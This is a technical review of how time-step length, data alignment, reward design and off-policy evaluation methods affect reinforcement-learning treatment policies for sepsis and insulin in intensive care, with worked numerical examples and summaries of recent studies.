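Before running any algorithm, designers of a treatment policy choose how long a time step lasts, which measurements to pair with which treatment, and what to reward. Patient records do not show which choices are right, so researchers test them by changing one, keeping the rest of the method fixed, and comparing the resulting policies. They run these experiments on stored records or on simulated patients, which let them observe the response to any treatment but reduce physiology to a set of equations.

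### Temporal misalignment

In four hours, staff may read a patient's blood pressure many times and change a drug dose more than once. Developers who use four-hour steps combine these readings and dose changes into one state and one action, which removes the order in which they happened.

A hypothetical patient has mean arterial pressure recorded every hour. The pressure is 70 mm Hg from midnight until 03:00, 66 at 04:00 and 54 at 05:00. A nurse starts norepinephrine at 05:15. The pressure is 70 at 06:00 and 74 from 07:00 until noon. The averages of the three four-hour blocks are 70, 66 and 74 mm Hg. The apparent effect of the drug depends on how the developer pairs these numbers with the treatment.

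| Pairing | Pressure before treatment | Pressure after treatment | Apparent effect of norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements and treatment from the same block | 66 (04:00 to 08:00) | 74 (08:00 to 12:00) | Rise of 8 |
| Treatment paired with the previous block's measurements | 70 (00:00 to 04:00) | 66 (04:00 to 08:00) | Fall of 4 |
| Actual times | 54 (05:00) | 70 (06:00) | Rise of 16 |

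When measurements and treatment come from the same block, the "before" value of 66 includes the readings of 70 and 74 taken after the drug was started, so the state that should describe the patient before treatment already contains part of the treatment's effect. This error is called temporal misalignment, and it causes look-ahead bias because the policy learns from information that nobody had at 05:15. An average of 66 in the training data can mean that a patient collapsed and recovered on norepinephrine, while at the bedside it would more often mean that an untreated patient's pressure is drifting down.

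The usual remedy is to shift the treatment by one block, so that the state contains only measurements from before the treatment's block. Sun and Tang do this in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, where the state summarises everything up to the end of one block and the action is what clinicians gave during the next.

Shifting removes the look-ahead but can reverse cause and effect. In the shifted data from the example, norepinephrine appears to lower the pressure from 70 to 66, because the reading of 54 that prompted the nurse to start the drug now counts as part of its result. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens in real records. Among 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who were receiving insulin infusions, they found 39,342 cases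 in which staff increased insulin after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped it after a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes. After they grouped the data with the shifted alignment, more than 70% of these pairs of readings and responses appeared in the wrong causal order, even with one-hour blocks, and longer blocks made the problem worse.

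A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a glucose reading falls at a random moment within a one-hour block and the response follows 14 minutes later, both land in the same block 1 − 14/60 = 77% of the time. With four-hour blocks, this rises to 1 − 14/240 = 94%. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and often merged several insulin adjustments into one apparent decision.

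Frost and colleagues counted these reversals for insulin but not in sepsis data. Sepsis data probably contain them too, because ICU staff watch blood pressure continuously and can adjust a vasopressor within minutes.

### The length of the time step

Shorter steps should reduce the damage, since fewer events fall in the same block. Yet four-hour steps have remained the convention in sepsis research since the AI Clinician. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps, two used only one-hour steps and one tried both.

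Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, 5.9% of which ended in death. Each record covered up to 80 hours around the onset of sepsis. The state summarised 38 variables, and the actions were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with the fluid ranges scaled to the length of the step. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death. The learning algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, excludes treatments that clinicians would have been unlikely to choose in a given state.

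To compare the policies fairly, Sun and Tang scored each one on data grouped at all four step lengths. They scored four-hour policies on one-hour data by assuming that the dose stayed the same for four hours. The four-hour data contained no measurements from within each block, so they applied a one-hour policy's choice for the first hour to all four hours. This removed the one-hour policy's main advantage, the ability to react every hour.

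The scores come from a method that gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembled the policy's. The clinicians' own treatment scored 94.09, the percentage of patients who survived. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would provide as much information as the reweighted group.

| Step length of the policy | Score on 1-hour data | Score on 2-hour data | Score on 4-hour data | Score on 8-hour data |
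|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Range of effective sample sizes | 26 to 50 | 45 to 81 | 144 to 163 | 306 to 341 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall, but the evidence for this is weak. The four-hour policy has the highest score on one-hour data and the lowest on two-hour data. Of the 16 scores in the table, 15 have a 95% confidence interval that includes the clinicians' 94.09, and the other interval starts at 94.12. The test group had roughly 2,750 patients, but the scores on one-hour data are based on the equivalent of 26 to 50 patients.

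Shorter steps reduce the effective sample size because they create more decisions. A stay of 80 hours has ten steps of eight hours but 80 steps of one hour, and each step is another chance for the policy to depart from what the clinicians did. Short steps may therefore be harder to test on records, even if they suit patients better.

The algorithm needs an estimate of how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, and the method of estimation mattered at least as much as the step length. The policies in the table used estimates based on clinicians' choices in the most similar recorded states. When Sun and Tang instead estimated the probabilities with a neural network trained alongside the policy, the policies scored below the clinicians in 12 of 32 comparisons, up from 7 of 32 with the first method, and the ranking of the step lengths changed. With both methods, many policies scored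 better than the clinicians but recommended a substantially different mix of doses, which Sun and Tang acknowledge may limit their clinical use.

The comparison left out stays shorter than eight hours so that every patient appeared at every step length. It therefore provides little evidence about patients who died or recovered very quickly, for whom timing may matter most.

### A simulated trial of temporal resampling

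Sun and Tang could score their policies only on data they had already grouped into blocks. If the grouping distorts the records, the scores may not reflect the resulting harm. Frost and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where they could use a policy to treat virtual patients and compare the actual results with the estimate.

Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies of automated insulin delivery. The original simulator allows a new insulin dose at regular times. They changed it so that decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours, to crudely imitate irregular clinical work. They produced the training records by having a moderately good policy, standing in for a competent clinician, treat the virtual patients.

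The team made four versions of these records. One kept the actual decision times. Another counted a new decision every ten minutes, so an infusion rate held for an hour became six decisions. The last two grouped the data into blocks of two and four hours, with the shifted alignment. The team trained three algorithms on each version: conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning (another cautious offline method), and behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded decisions. They then used each resulting policy to treat six virtual patients who were not in the training data.

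| Training data | Result in the simulator | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Actual decision times | Both Q-learning methods did much better than the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| A decision every 10 minutes | Modest improvement with implicit Q-learning, otherwise none | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | No improvement | Far too high |
| Four-hour blocks | All three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician | Far too high |

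Policies trained on four-hour blocks did up to 60% worse than those trained on the actual times, and off-policy evaluation did not detect the harm. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on the records to predict the total reward a policy would earn. For the policies trained on blocks, which at best matched the simulated clinician, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. The evaluation model was trained on the same grouped data as the policies, so it learned the same false sequences of cause and effect. More patients would not have helped if their data were grouped in the same way.

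The poor results with ten-minute decisions have a different cause. Such a policy is trained as if it can correct a dose frequently, so it may choose one that is safe for ten minutes but dangerous for two hours. Frost and colleagues also suspect that errors accumulate when one two-hour infusion becomes twelve decisions, because each choice can lead the patient further from the recorded cases. That would explain why these policies performed poorly even when the simulator allowed a decision every ten minutes.

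The size of the effect may not carry over to intensive care. The virtual patients have one disease and receive one drug, and the policy uses only glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrate intake. The intervals between decisions were random, whereas clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse, which makes the timing informative. Glucose also responds within hours, while sepsis policies are usually trained on survival. The experiment does show, in a case where the researchers knew the right answer, that an estimate from records can be badly wrong without any warning sign.

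This matters because few groups test their policies on anything other than existing records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026, 43 of which had resampled their data into regular intervals. Only three studies had tested a policy prospectively in people and two in a simulator. The other 45 relied on records alone.

*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) provides a dataset that records 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV at the times they occurred, without grouping them into time blocks. Every glucose measurement marks a decision, because that is when a clinician would most likely ask for advice. Leaving the infusion unchanged counts as an action. The paper models the decisions as a semi-Markov decision process, a Markov decision process in which the time between decisions can vary.

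In practice, the fixed-step and variable-time versions differ mainly in how they discount future rewards. In the fixed-step version, Frost and Harris multiplied rewards by 0.95 for each decision, so a result five decisions away kept 77% of its value whether it came after two hours or twenty. In the variable-time version they multiplied by 0.999 for each minute, so a result two hours away kept 89% of its value and one twenty hours away kept 30%. They trained both Q-learning algorithms under each assumption and got different policies from the same records. Fitted Q-evaluation scored all of these policies above the clinicians' actual treatment, but no patient received their recommendations, so it is unknown which version would control glucose better. Accurate timing also does not correct for confounding by indication.

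### Simulated patients who differ from one another

Other simulators test whether a policy copes with variation between patients. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) presents DTR-Bench, a platform with four simulated tasks: chemotherapy, combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy, sepsis, and blood glucose control. Researchers can add measurement noise, differences in how patients process drugs, and missing data. Commonly used algorithms performed inconsistently when these were added, so an algorithm's performance on a simplified task does not reliably predict its performance on a realistic one.

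Luo also tested large language models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families, which are now several generations old, on the simulated diabetes task. When the prompt contained clinical knowledge, the models sometimes matched or beat policies trained specifically for the task. They also confused units and recommended unsafe doses.

DTR-Bench, like most such platforms, moves patients forward in fixed time steps. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that runs in continuous time and models each virtual patient on a real one. For the sepsis version, they fitted a separate model to the record of each of 770 patients from MIMIC-III. Each model combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them. It takes the patient's current state, the treatment and any length of time, and returns the patient's state at the end of that time.

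Wang and colleagues used these models to compare three degrees of personalisation. An individual policy was trained on a model of the patient it would treat, a cluster policy on a model of ten similar patients, and a population policy on a model of all the training patients in a group of 110. Some policies made decisions at fixed intervals, while others chose both the dose and how long to keep it before the next decision. The researchers tested the policies on 70 virtual patients not included in the cluster or population models. The table shows results for a safety-aware algorithm, with the SOFA score averaged over the whole simulated course.

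| Training | SOFA score, fixed timing | SOFA score, flexible timing | Time with lactate below 4 mmol/l, fixed timing | Time with lactate below 4 mmol/l, flexible timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own model | 6.41 | 6.20 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Cluster of similar patients | 7.23 | 7.16 | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Whole group | 7.96 | 7.45 | 89.2% | 89.4% |

With fixed timing, the cluster policy closed 47% of the gap in SOFA score between the population and individual policies (0.73 of 1.55 points), compared with 23% with flexible timing. By the end of the simulated course, it had a lower SOFA score than the population policy in 71% of patients under fixed timing and 66% under flexible timing, so for roughly three in ten patients, being treated as a member of a group of similar patients was no better than being treated as an average patient. Flexible timing lowered the average SOFA score at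 every level of personalisation, but it also reduced the time patients treated by the cluster policy spent at a safe lactate level.

The individual policies are a benchmark that no hospital could reach, because each model was fitted to the patient's entire course, including the part that a clinician would be trying to influence. The cluster results have a similar flaw, because Wang and colleagues grouped patients by how well their models predicted one another's courses and only then set the test patients aside. A test patient's cluster depends on a complete record, which nobody has at admission. Clinicians would have to guess the cluster from early measurements, and wrong guesses would reduce the benefit.

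Each model also learned the effect of treatment from one patient's record. If that patient never received a high vasopressor dose, the predicted response to one comes from the equations and the neural network's extrapolation. Because clinicians tend to raise the dose when a patient deteriorates, the model may have learned that the drug causes deterioration (confounding by indication). A policy can do well in such a simulator by exploiting its errors.

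When Wang and colleagues restricted the algorithms to fixed sets of simulated records and tested them on ten patients, the advantage of personalisation became less consistent. A conservative Q-learning policy trained on a cluster did worse than the one trained on everybody, although with a basic deep Q-learning algorithm the cluster policy gained as much as the individual one. In a second simulator, which they built for acute low blood pressure from a synthetic dataset, flexible timing raised the share of time at a safe pressure from 78% to 96% for the individual policies but lowered it from 77% to 62% for the cluster policies. With ten test patients and large differences between them, these figures are only tentative evidence that frequent or well-timed adjustment helps under a policy that suits the patient and may hurt under one that does not.

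### The choice of reward

A reward determines how much each outcome counts relative to the others, sometimes by accident. *ABC'S of AI* makes this point about OVISS, the study of when to start vasopressin, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a decrease in the norepinephrine dose. With these values, one dose reduction counts as much as 5 percentage points of survival, and the rewards for repeated reductions can add up.

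Suppose that 10% of patients die under treatment X and 20% under treatment Y, and that the norepinephrine dose falls twice on average under X and five times under Y. If a death scores −20 and each fall in dose scores +1, then without discounting X is worth −0.10 × 20 + 2 = 0 points and Y is worth −0.20 × 20 + 5 = 1 point. The policy would choose Y, although twice as many patients die under it. OVISS tried different discount factors in its sensitivity analyses, but this does not test the weight given to death relative to falls in dose.

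Rewarding survival alone avoids the problem, but it gives the algorithm only one number at the end of a stay, and that number is the same for a survivor who walks home and one who leaves on dialysis. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) based the reward on doctors' discharge summaries instead. A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, used the summaries of 25,370 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV to grade each course from 1 (death after rapid and perhaps avoidable deterioration) to 5 (survival with good recovery). It also rated how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. Three clinicians independently graded 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

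The next step turned the grades into a reward for every four-hour step. A neural network assigns a number r(s, a) to each combination of state and treatment, and the sum over a patient's stay is the total R. Training adjusts the network so that patients with better grades get higher totals, using the formula

P(patient i had the better course) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If patient i's total is 2 points higher than patient j's, the formula gives an 88% probability that i had the better course. Training gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in grades and to pairs whose summaries were more relevant to sepsis.

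Tan and colleagues then trained policies with four rewards, keeping the algorithm and its settings the same. The rewards were the learned reward, survival alone, a combination of SOFA score and lactate, and NEWS2, a score of abnormal vital signs. To compare the policies, they measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the doses each policy recommended and related that distance to the patient's outcome, adjusting for age, initial severity and chronic illness.

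The choice of reward made little difference to the association with mortality. When a patient's treatment was one standard deviation further from the policy's recommendations, the odds of death were about 62% higher with the learned reward and about 65% higher with either survival alone or SOFA with lactate. The learned reward had the strongest association with recovery, as patients whose treatment was one standard deviation further from its policy's recommendations had 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. Its policy also favoured lower doses, whereas outcome-based rewards led to more aggressive treatment. The ranking was the same among 4,404 patients in a Dutch database, but the associations were weaker.

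Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations, and the method probably favours policies that recommend little treatment. Because of confounding by indication, patients who received high doses tend to do worse, and their doses are far from what a low-dose policy recommends. Adjusting for how ill a patient was at the start does not remove this effect when the patient deteriorates later. Tan and colleagues tested a policy that chose doses at random and found only weak associations, but a policy that always recommended the lowest doses would have been a harder test. Luo argues for comparisons with simple rules of this kind.

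The learned reward is also partly circular. The model's input included the part of the summary that states where the patient went after discharge, and one of the outcomes compared was a score based on that destination. Clinicians also write the summary after they know how the stay ended, so the result can make a treatment look better or worse in their account.

### Instability across training runs

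Even with every design choice fixed, two training runs can give different policies, because the neural network starts from random values and the algorithm draws patient records in a random order. The policies are most likely to differ where two treatments have similar values. Suppose that the true values of two treatments are 60 and 58 points, on a scale where survival counts +100 and death −100, and that the error in each estimate varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 5. The worse treatment then gets the higher estimate in about 39% of runs. Choosing it lowers the patient's chance of survival by only 1 percentage point, but a clinician who consulted two versions of the same system would often get different answers, without any sign that the choice was close.

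Studies differ widely in how they handle variation between training runs. Frost and colleagues used 50 training runs for each experiment and reported the average of the middle half, so one unusually good run could not determine the result. Wang and colleagues trained each MedGym policy once, so small differences between their policies, such as the 0.07-point gap between the two cluster policies' SOFA scores, could be due to chance.

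Sun and Tang trained policies from five random starting points with eight settings of the algorithm's caution threshold, then chose among the resulting 40 policies for each step length. Selecting the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If all 40 policies had a true value of 94 and their scores had independent random errors of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 97 on average. Sun and Tang limited this effect by choosing policies on one group of patients and reporting their scores on another, and by requiring a minimum effective sample size. Some policies' scores still became unreliable on the new patients. One eight-hour policy scored 96.9 on two-hour data, apparently better than the clinicians, but with an effective sample size of only 2.2.

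In 2020 Lu and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis of a sepsis policy learned by deep reinforcement learning. According to Sun and Tang, the analysis found that changing from four-hour to one-hour steps significantly altered the policy. Developers can get some protection by training many runs and checking, state by state, whether they recommend the same treatment. Where the runs disagree, the records do not support a firm recommendation. Agreement is weaker evidence in favour of a recommendation, because every run learns from the same records and repeats any errors introduced by the grouping of the data or by confounding by indication.

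## How a policy is scored from past patient records

A policy that is the same in every training run may still be worse than the treatment patients already receive. Off-policy evaluation tries to determine this from past patient records, either by giving extra weight to patients who received the treatment the policy recommends or by fitting a model that predicts the policy's results. Many clinical papers also simply compare the death rates of patients whose treatment matched the policy and those whose treatment did not.

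### Importance weights

Suppose doctors chose either a low or a high dose of a vasopressor once for each of 1,000 patients. They usually gave the high dose to sicker patients, and only sicker patients benefited from it.

| Patients | Low dose | Deaths on low dose | High dose | Deaths on high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick (700) | 600 | 60 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Sicker (300) | 50 | 25 (50%) | 250 | 100 (40%) |
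| All (1,000) | 650 | 85 (13%) | 350 | 110 (31%) |

In total, 195 patients (19.5%) died under the doctors' treatment. A candidate policy recommends the low dose for everyone. If patients within each row are otherwise alike, 10% of the less sick and 50% of the sicker patients would die under this policy. That is 70 + 150 = 220 deaths, or 22%, so the policy is worse than the doctors.

Importance sampling recovers the 22% from the 650 patients who received the low dose. It weights each patient by the ratio

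ρ = π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the treatment a that the patient received in state s, and π_b(a | s) is the probability that clinicians chose it. The policy always chooses the low dose, so the numerator is 1 for patients who received it and 0 for the rest. Doctors gave the low dose to 86% of the less sick patients, who get a weight of 1/0.86 = 1.17, and to 17% of the sicker ones, who get a weight of 6. The 50 sicker patients on the low dose thus stand in for all 300. The weighted deaths are 60 × 1.17 + 25 × 6 = 220, and the weights add up to 1,000.

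A stay in intensive care involves many decisions, so the weight w of a patient is the product of the ratios at every step. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version that most sepsis studies use, weighted importance sampling:

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the discounted sum of rewards for patient i, and the sums run over all patients. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. It is correct on average, but a few huge weights can push a single estimate far from the truth. The weighted version is somewhat biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the sample grows, and the estimate always stays within the range of the observed values of Rᵢ. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) scored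 a sepsis policy on a scale from −100 to 100, and the ordinary estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude.

The probabilities of clinicians' treatment choices are also estimates. When the number of states is limited, researchers count how often clinicians chose each treatment in each state. With continuous measurements, they train a classifier to predict the clinicians' choice. Small errors matter most for rare treatments. If the classifier estimated the chance of a low dose for sicker patients at 10% instead of 17%, the weight of those who received one would rise from 6 to 10 and the estimated mortality from 22% to 27%.

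### Effective sample size

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the sample. The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the patients who match the policy have the same weight, the ESS is the number of those patients. If one patient's weight is far larger than all the others combined, the ESS is close to 1. In the example, the ESS is 1,000² / (600 × 1.17² + 50 × 6²) = 382, so the 650 matching patients provide about as much information as 382 equally weighted ones.

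If the policy recommends one treatment per step, a patient keeps a non-zero weight only if the clinicians chose that treatment at every step, so the number of such patients falls quickly as steps are added. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would match at every step, assuming agreement at one step is independent of agreement at the others. Eight steps could be eight days with one decision a day, 18 steps are the usual three days in four-hour blocks, and 72 steps are three days in one-hour blocks.

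| Agreement at each step | Matches over 8 steps | Matches over 18 steps | Matches over 72 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39 | 0.04 | practically none |
| 80% | 1,678 | 180 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 4,305 | 1,501 | 5 |
| 95% | 6,634 | 3,972 | 249 |

If clinicians have a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, about 4 patients in a million would match it over all 18 steps. Researchers would need about 260 million patients to find 1,000 matches. At 80% agreement, they would need about 55,000, roughly three times the number of sepsis stays in a typical MIMIC-III cohort.

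Agreement between clinicians and the policy is not independent from step to step, and the patients who match are unusual. In a test group of 3,855 patients with sepsis, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. These patients' records averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice in each state matched only 167 patients, with an average of six steps. Such estimates therefore mainly describe patients with short stays.

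This selection can favour absurd policies. When Gottesman and colleagues scored a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, one weighted method ranked it above both the learned policy and the doctors, because the only patients left in the calculation were those who had needed neither treatment.

A common remedy is to soften the policy so that every treatment has some chance of being chosen. Tang and Wiens give the example of a policy that follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the remaining treatments at random. With 25 treatments, each of the other 24 has a probability of about 0.04%. No patient then has a weight of exactly zero, but a single disagreement between the clinician and the recommendation still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. The effective sample size may therefore hardly improve.

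Rare treatments can make the estimate unreliable even when each patient has few decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied the choice of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, with two decisions per patient. The effective sample size (ESS) was 0.21% of the sample, which Rhee attributes to a treatment that doctors gave to only 2.5% of patients. If a policy recommends such a treatment, a typical patient who received it has a weight of about 40 for one decision and 1,600 for two.

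An effective sample size of 50 gives only a rough estimate of a policy's value. Suppose a study scores survival as +100 and death as −100, and estimates the value of a learned policy at 70 points (85% survival) and that of the clinicians at 60 (80% survival). With an effective sample size of 50, the standard error of the learned policy's value is about 10 points, so the 95% interval extends about 20 points either way. The apparent 10-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

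### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by learning the value function of the policy under test. It starts from an arbitrary Q and, for every recorded step, calculates a target:

target = r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over all treatments a′ in the next state s′. A model, usually a neural network, then learns to predict these targets from the state and the treatment given. These steps repeat with the updated Q until the values settle. The policy's score is the average value of its recommended treatments in the patients' first states.

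Fitted Q-evaluation differs from Q-learning only in the value it uses for the next step. Suppose norepinephrine has a value of 60 in the next state, fluid has a value of 40, and the policy recommends fluid. Fitted Q-evaluation uses 40 because its purpose is to score the policy as it stands, whereas Q-learning would use 60, the value of the best treatment. The target does not depend on the clinician's choice in the next state, so fitted Q-evaluation can learn from a patient even after the clinicians departed from the policy.

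Tang and Wiens compared four evaluation methods on a simulated sepsis task, where they could check the true results. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked candidate policies best, but it needs a separate model for each policy, so they suggest first narrowing down the candidates with a method that takes less computation. Fitted Q-evaluation is also much better than scoring a policy by its own training values. In the stroke data, Rhee found that those training values put the improvement over doctors at 5 to 131 times the figure from fitted Q-evaluation.

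A good ranking does not guarantee an accurate score. Where clinicians rarely gave a treatment, the model has to extrapolate, and its estimates can be far too optimistic, as Frost and colleagues showed in insulin simulations. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same kind of error in a learned policy that tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because there were hardly any examples of withholding treatment, the algorithm estimated that doing so might be better.

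Another approach models how patients change from step to step and simulates the policy in that model. It has the same weakness. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the doctors' treatment scored about 30 points. With their discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a score of 50 would mean that every patient survived. The model gave the learned policy about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave after about seven steps. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark that turns MIMIC-III into a simulated patient population, has a similar problem. In one version of its model, the best policy saved 96% of patients, compared with 77% in the records. Choosing treatments at random saved 74%, almost as many as the care patients actually received, which suggests that the model does not capture the harm of bad treatment.

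Doubly robust methods use importance weights to correct errors in a fitted value function. The estimate is sound if either the weights or the value function is sound, but poor if both are poor. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) scored several policies on 500 patients from MIMIC-III with a doubly robust method and with fitted Q-evaluation. For random treatment and for one learned policy, the doubly robust estimate was negative and the fitted Q-evaluation estimate was positive. Only one policy beat the clinicians on both measures.

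Results also vary with the reward and the metric. In a case study of more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data, *Position* (2024) found that random baselines sometimes beat reinforcement learning. One favourable score from one method therefore gives readers too little information to judge a policy.

### Concordance and confounding by indication

Concordance analysis compares the death rates of patients whose treatment agreed with the policy and patients whose treatment did not, without using weights or value functions. In the example of 1,000 patients, 13% of those who received the recommended low dose died, against 31% of the others. The policy seems to cut mortality by more than half, but following it would have caused 25 additional deaths.

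The error is confounding by indication, since doctors gave the high dose mainly to sicker patients. Within each row of the table, the apparent advantage of the low dose disappears or reverses.

A graded form of the analysis plots mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If the policy is good, mortality is expected to be lowest where the difference is zero, giving a U-shaped curve. Gottesman and colleagues found this shape for their learned policy, but also for a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

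The cause was partly how the study grouped doses. One level was zero, and the other four each held a quarter of the doses given. Because a few patients received very large doses, the typical values of all but the top level were close to zero on the scale of the plot. Most recommendations therefore counted as almost no drug, and the curve mainly showed that patients on high doses died more often.

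Researchers can adjust a concordance analysis for severity, as importance sampling does through the state, but either method can adjust only for what the records contain. Suppose the doctors in the example judged severity at the bedside but nobody recorded it. All 1,000 patients then share one state, in which 65% received the low dose. Every matching patient gets the same weight, 1/0.65 = 1.54, and weighted importance sampling puts mortality under the policy at 13%. Fitted Q-evaluation also gives 13%, because it can learn only the average outcome on the low dose. The ESS is 650, compared with 382 when severity was recorded, so the estimate looks more reliable even though it is wrong.

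All three methods give the same wrong answer in this case. Zhao's (2026) review of the evidence a policy needs before use, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, therefore treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic that does not test the assumptions they share.

For sepsis, the assumption that the records contain every reason for treatment is hard to defend. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers it likely to be violated in MIMIC-III, because doctors probably used information that is not in the database. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a case in which staff often stop vasopressors because care has turned to comfort, but the records do not label this change of goal. Because these falling doses are followed by death, an algorithm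 may learn to treat dose reduction as dangerous. The bias here makes low doses look harmful, whereas in the earlier example it made them look safe, so researchers cannot assume a direction and correct for it.

The reward can also account for severity. Rhee applied fitted Q-evaluation to 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward based mainly on disability three months later. When the reward also penalised early worsening, the learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), a small effect given that one point on the seven-level disability scale corresponds to 0.167. The result still passed a standard test for hidden confounding, the E-value, which estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain it. The E-value was 18.37, a far stronger link than most plausible factors would have.

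Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition at admission and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could explain (p = 0.291). Rhee interprets this to mean that the original reward measured both how sick patients were and how well treatment worked.

It is less clear why the gap between the policies shrank. Subtracting a number fixed at admission lowers the value of every policy equally, so in an exact evaluation it could not change the gap. The prediction model used 743 features and the policy's state only 421, so the state may have lacked some information on severity. Errors in the fitted values, or differences between the policies learned from the two rewards, could also contribute. The subtraction may also remove some real treatment effect, but Rhee puts this at no more than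 27%, too little to account for a fall of three quarters. Whatever the cause, an advantage that shrinks this much after the subtraction is a poor basis for treating patients.

### Covariate balance

In a randomised trial, the treatment groups are similar at the start because patients are assigned at random. Importance weights are meant to make the groups in patient records similar too, and researchers can check whether they do. In the example, 8% of patients on the low dose (50 of 650) were in the sicker group, compared with 71% of those on the high dose. After weighting, the share is 30% in both dose groups, as in the whole population. Epidemiologists call this similarity covariate balance and routinely check it when they compare treatments using patient records.

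In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied the check to the standard sepsis task, which has up to 18 four-hour steps and 25 treatments. They trained models to predict the clinicians' choices, calculated the weights and compared patients with different treatment sequences. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps and less alike after that. The groups did not meet the usual threshold for acceptable balance. In the later steps, some numbers in the calculation grew too large for the computer to represent.

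Simplifying the problem helped a little. With five fluid doses as the only treatments, balance on test data improved for the first four steps. Also cutting the records to five steps improved balance for all five. However, shortening the records did not help consistently, and the simplified problem leaves out vasopressors.

Spear and colleagues also found that two popular ways of stabilising the weights make the check misleading. One caps the largest weights, and the other divides each weight by their sum, as weighted importance sampling does. Over a long stay, nearly every weight reaches the cap, so nearly all patients have the same weight and the check repeats the unweighted comparison. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect when hardly any patients share a treatment sequence. With both methods, balance then appears to hold or improve even though the weights no longer have any effect.

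Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the result could mean either that the models of clinicians' choices are wrong or confounded, or that the check is too noisy for stays this long. In either case, the sepsis studies lack a form of support that epidemiologists would expect. Good balance would not rule out hidden confounding, although Spear and colleagues present the check as a test for it, because the check can compare only recorded variables. When the doctors in the example judge severity by eye, all recorded variables are identical and balance is perfect, but the estimate is still 13% instead of 22%.

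### What more data can fix

Adding patients reduces random error but not confounding. When severity is unrecorded, the 95% interval around the 13% estimate extends about 2.6 percentage points either way with 1,000 patients and less than 0.1 points with a million, but the true figure is 22% in both cases.

| Source of error | Do more records of the same kind help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
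| Few patients match the policy | Yes, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of steps | Fewer decisions, or a policy closer to usual care |
| Bias of weighted importance sampling in small samples | Yes | Checking the ESS |
| A treatment that some clinicians give rarely | Yes | Pooling data from hospitals with different habits |
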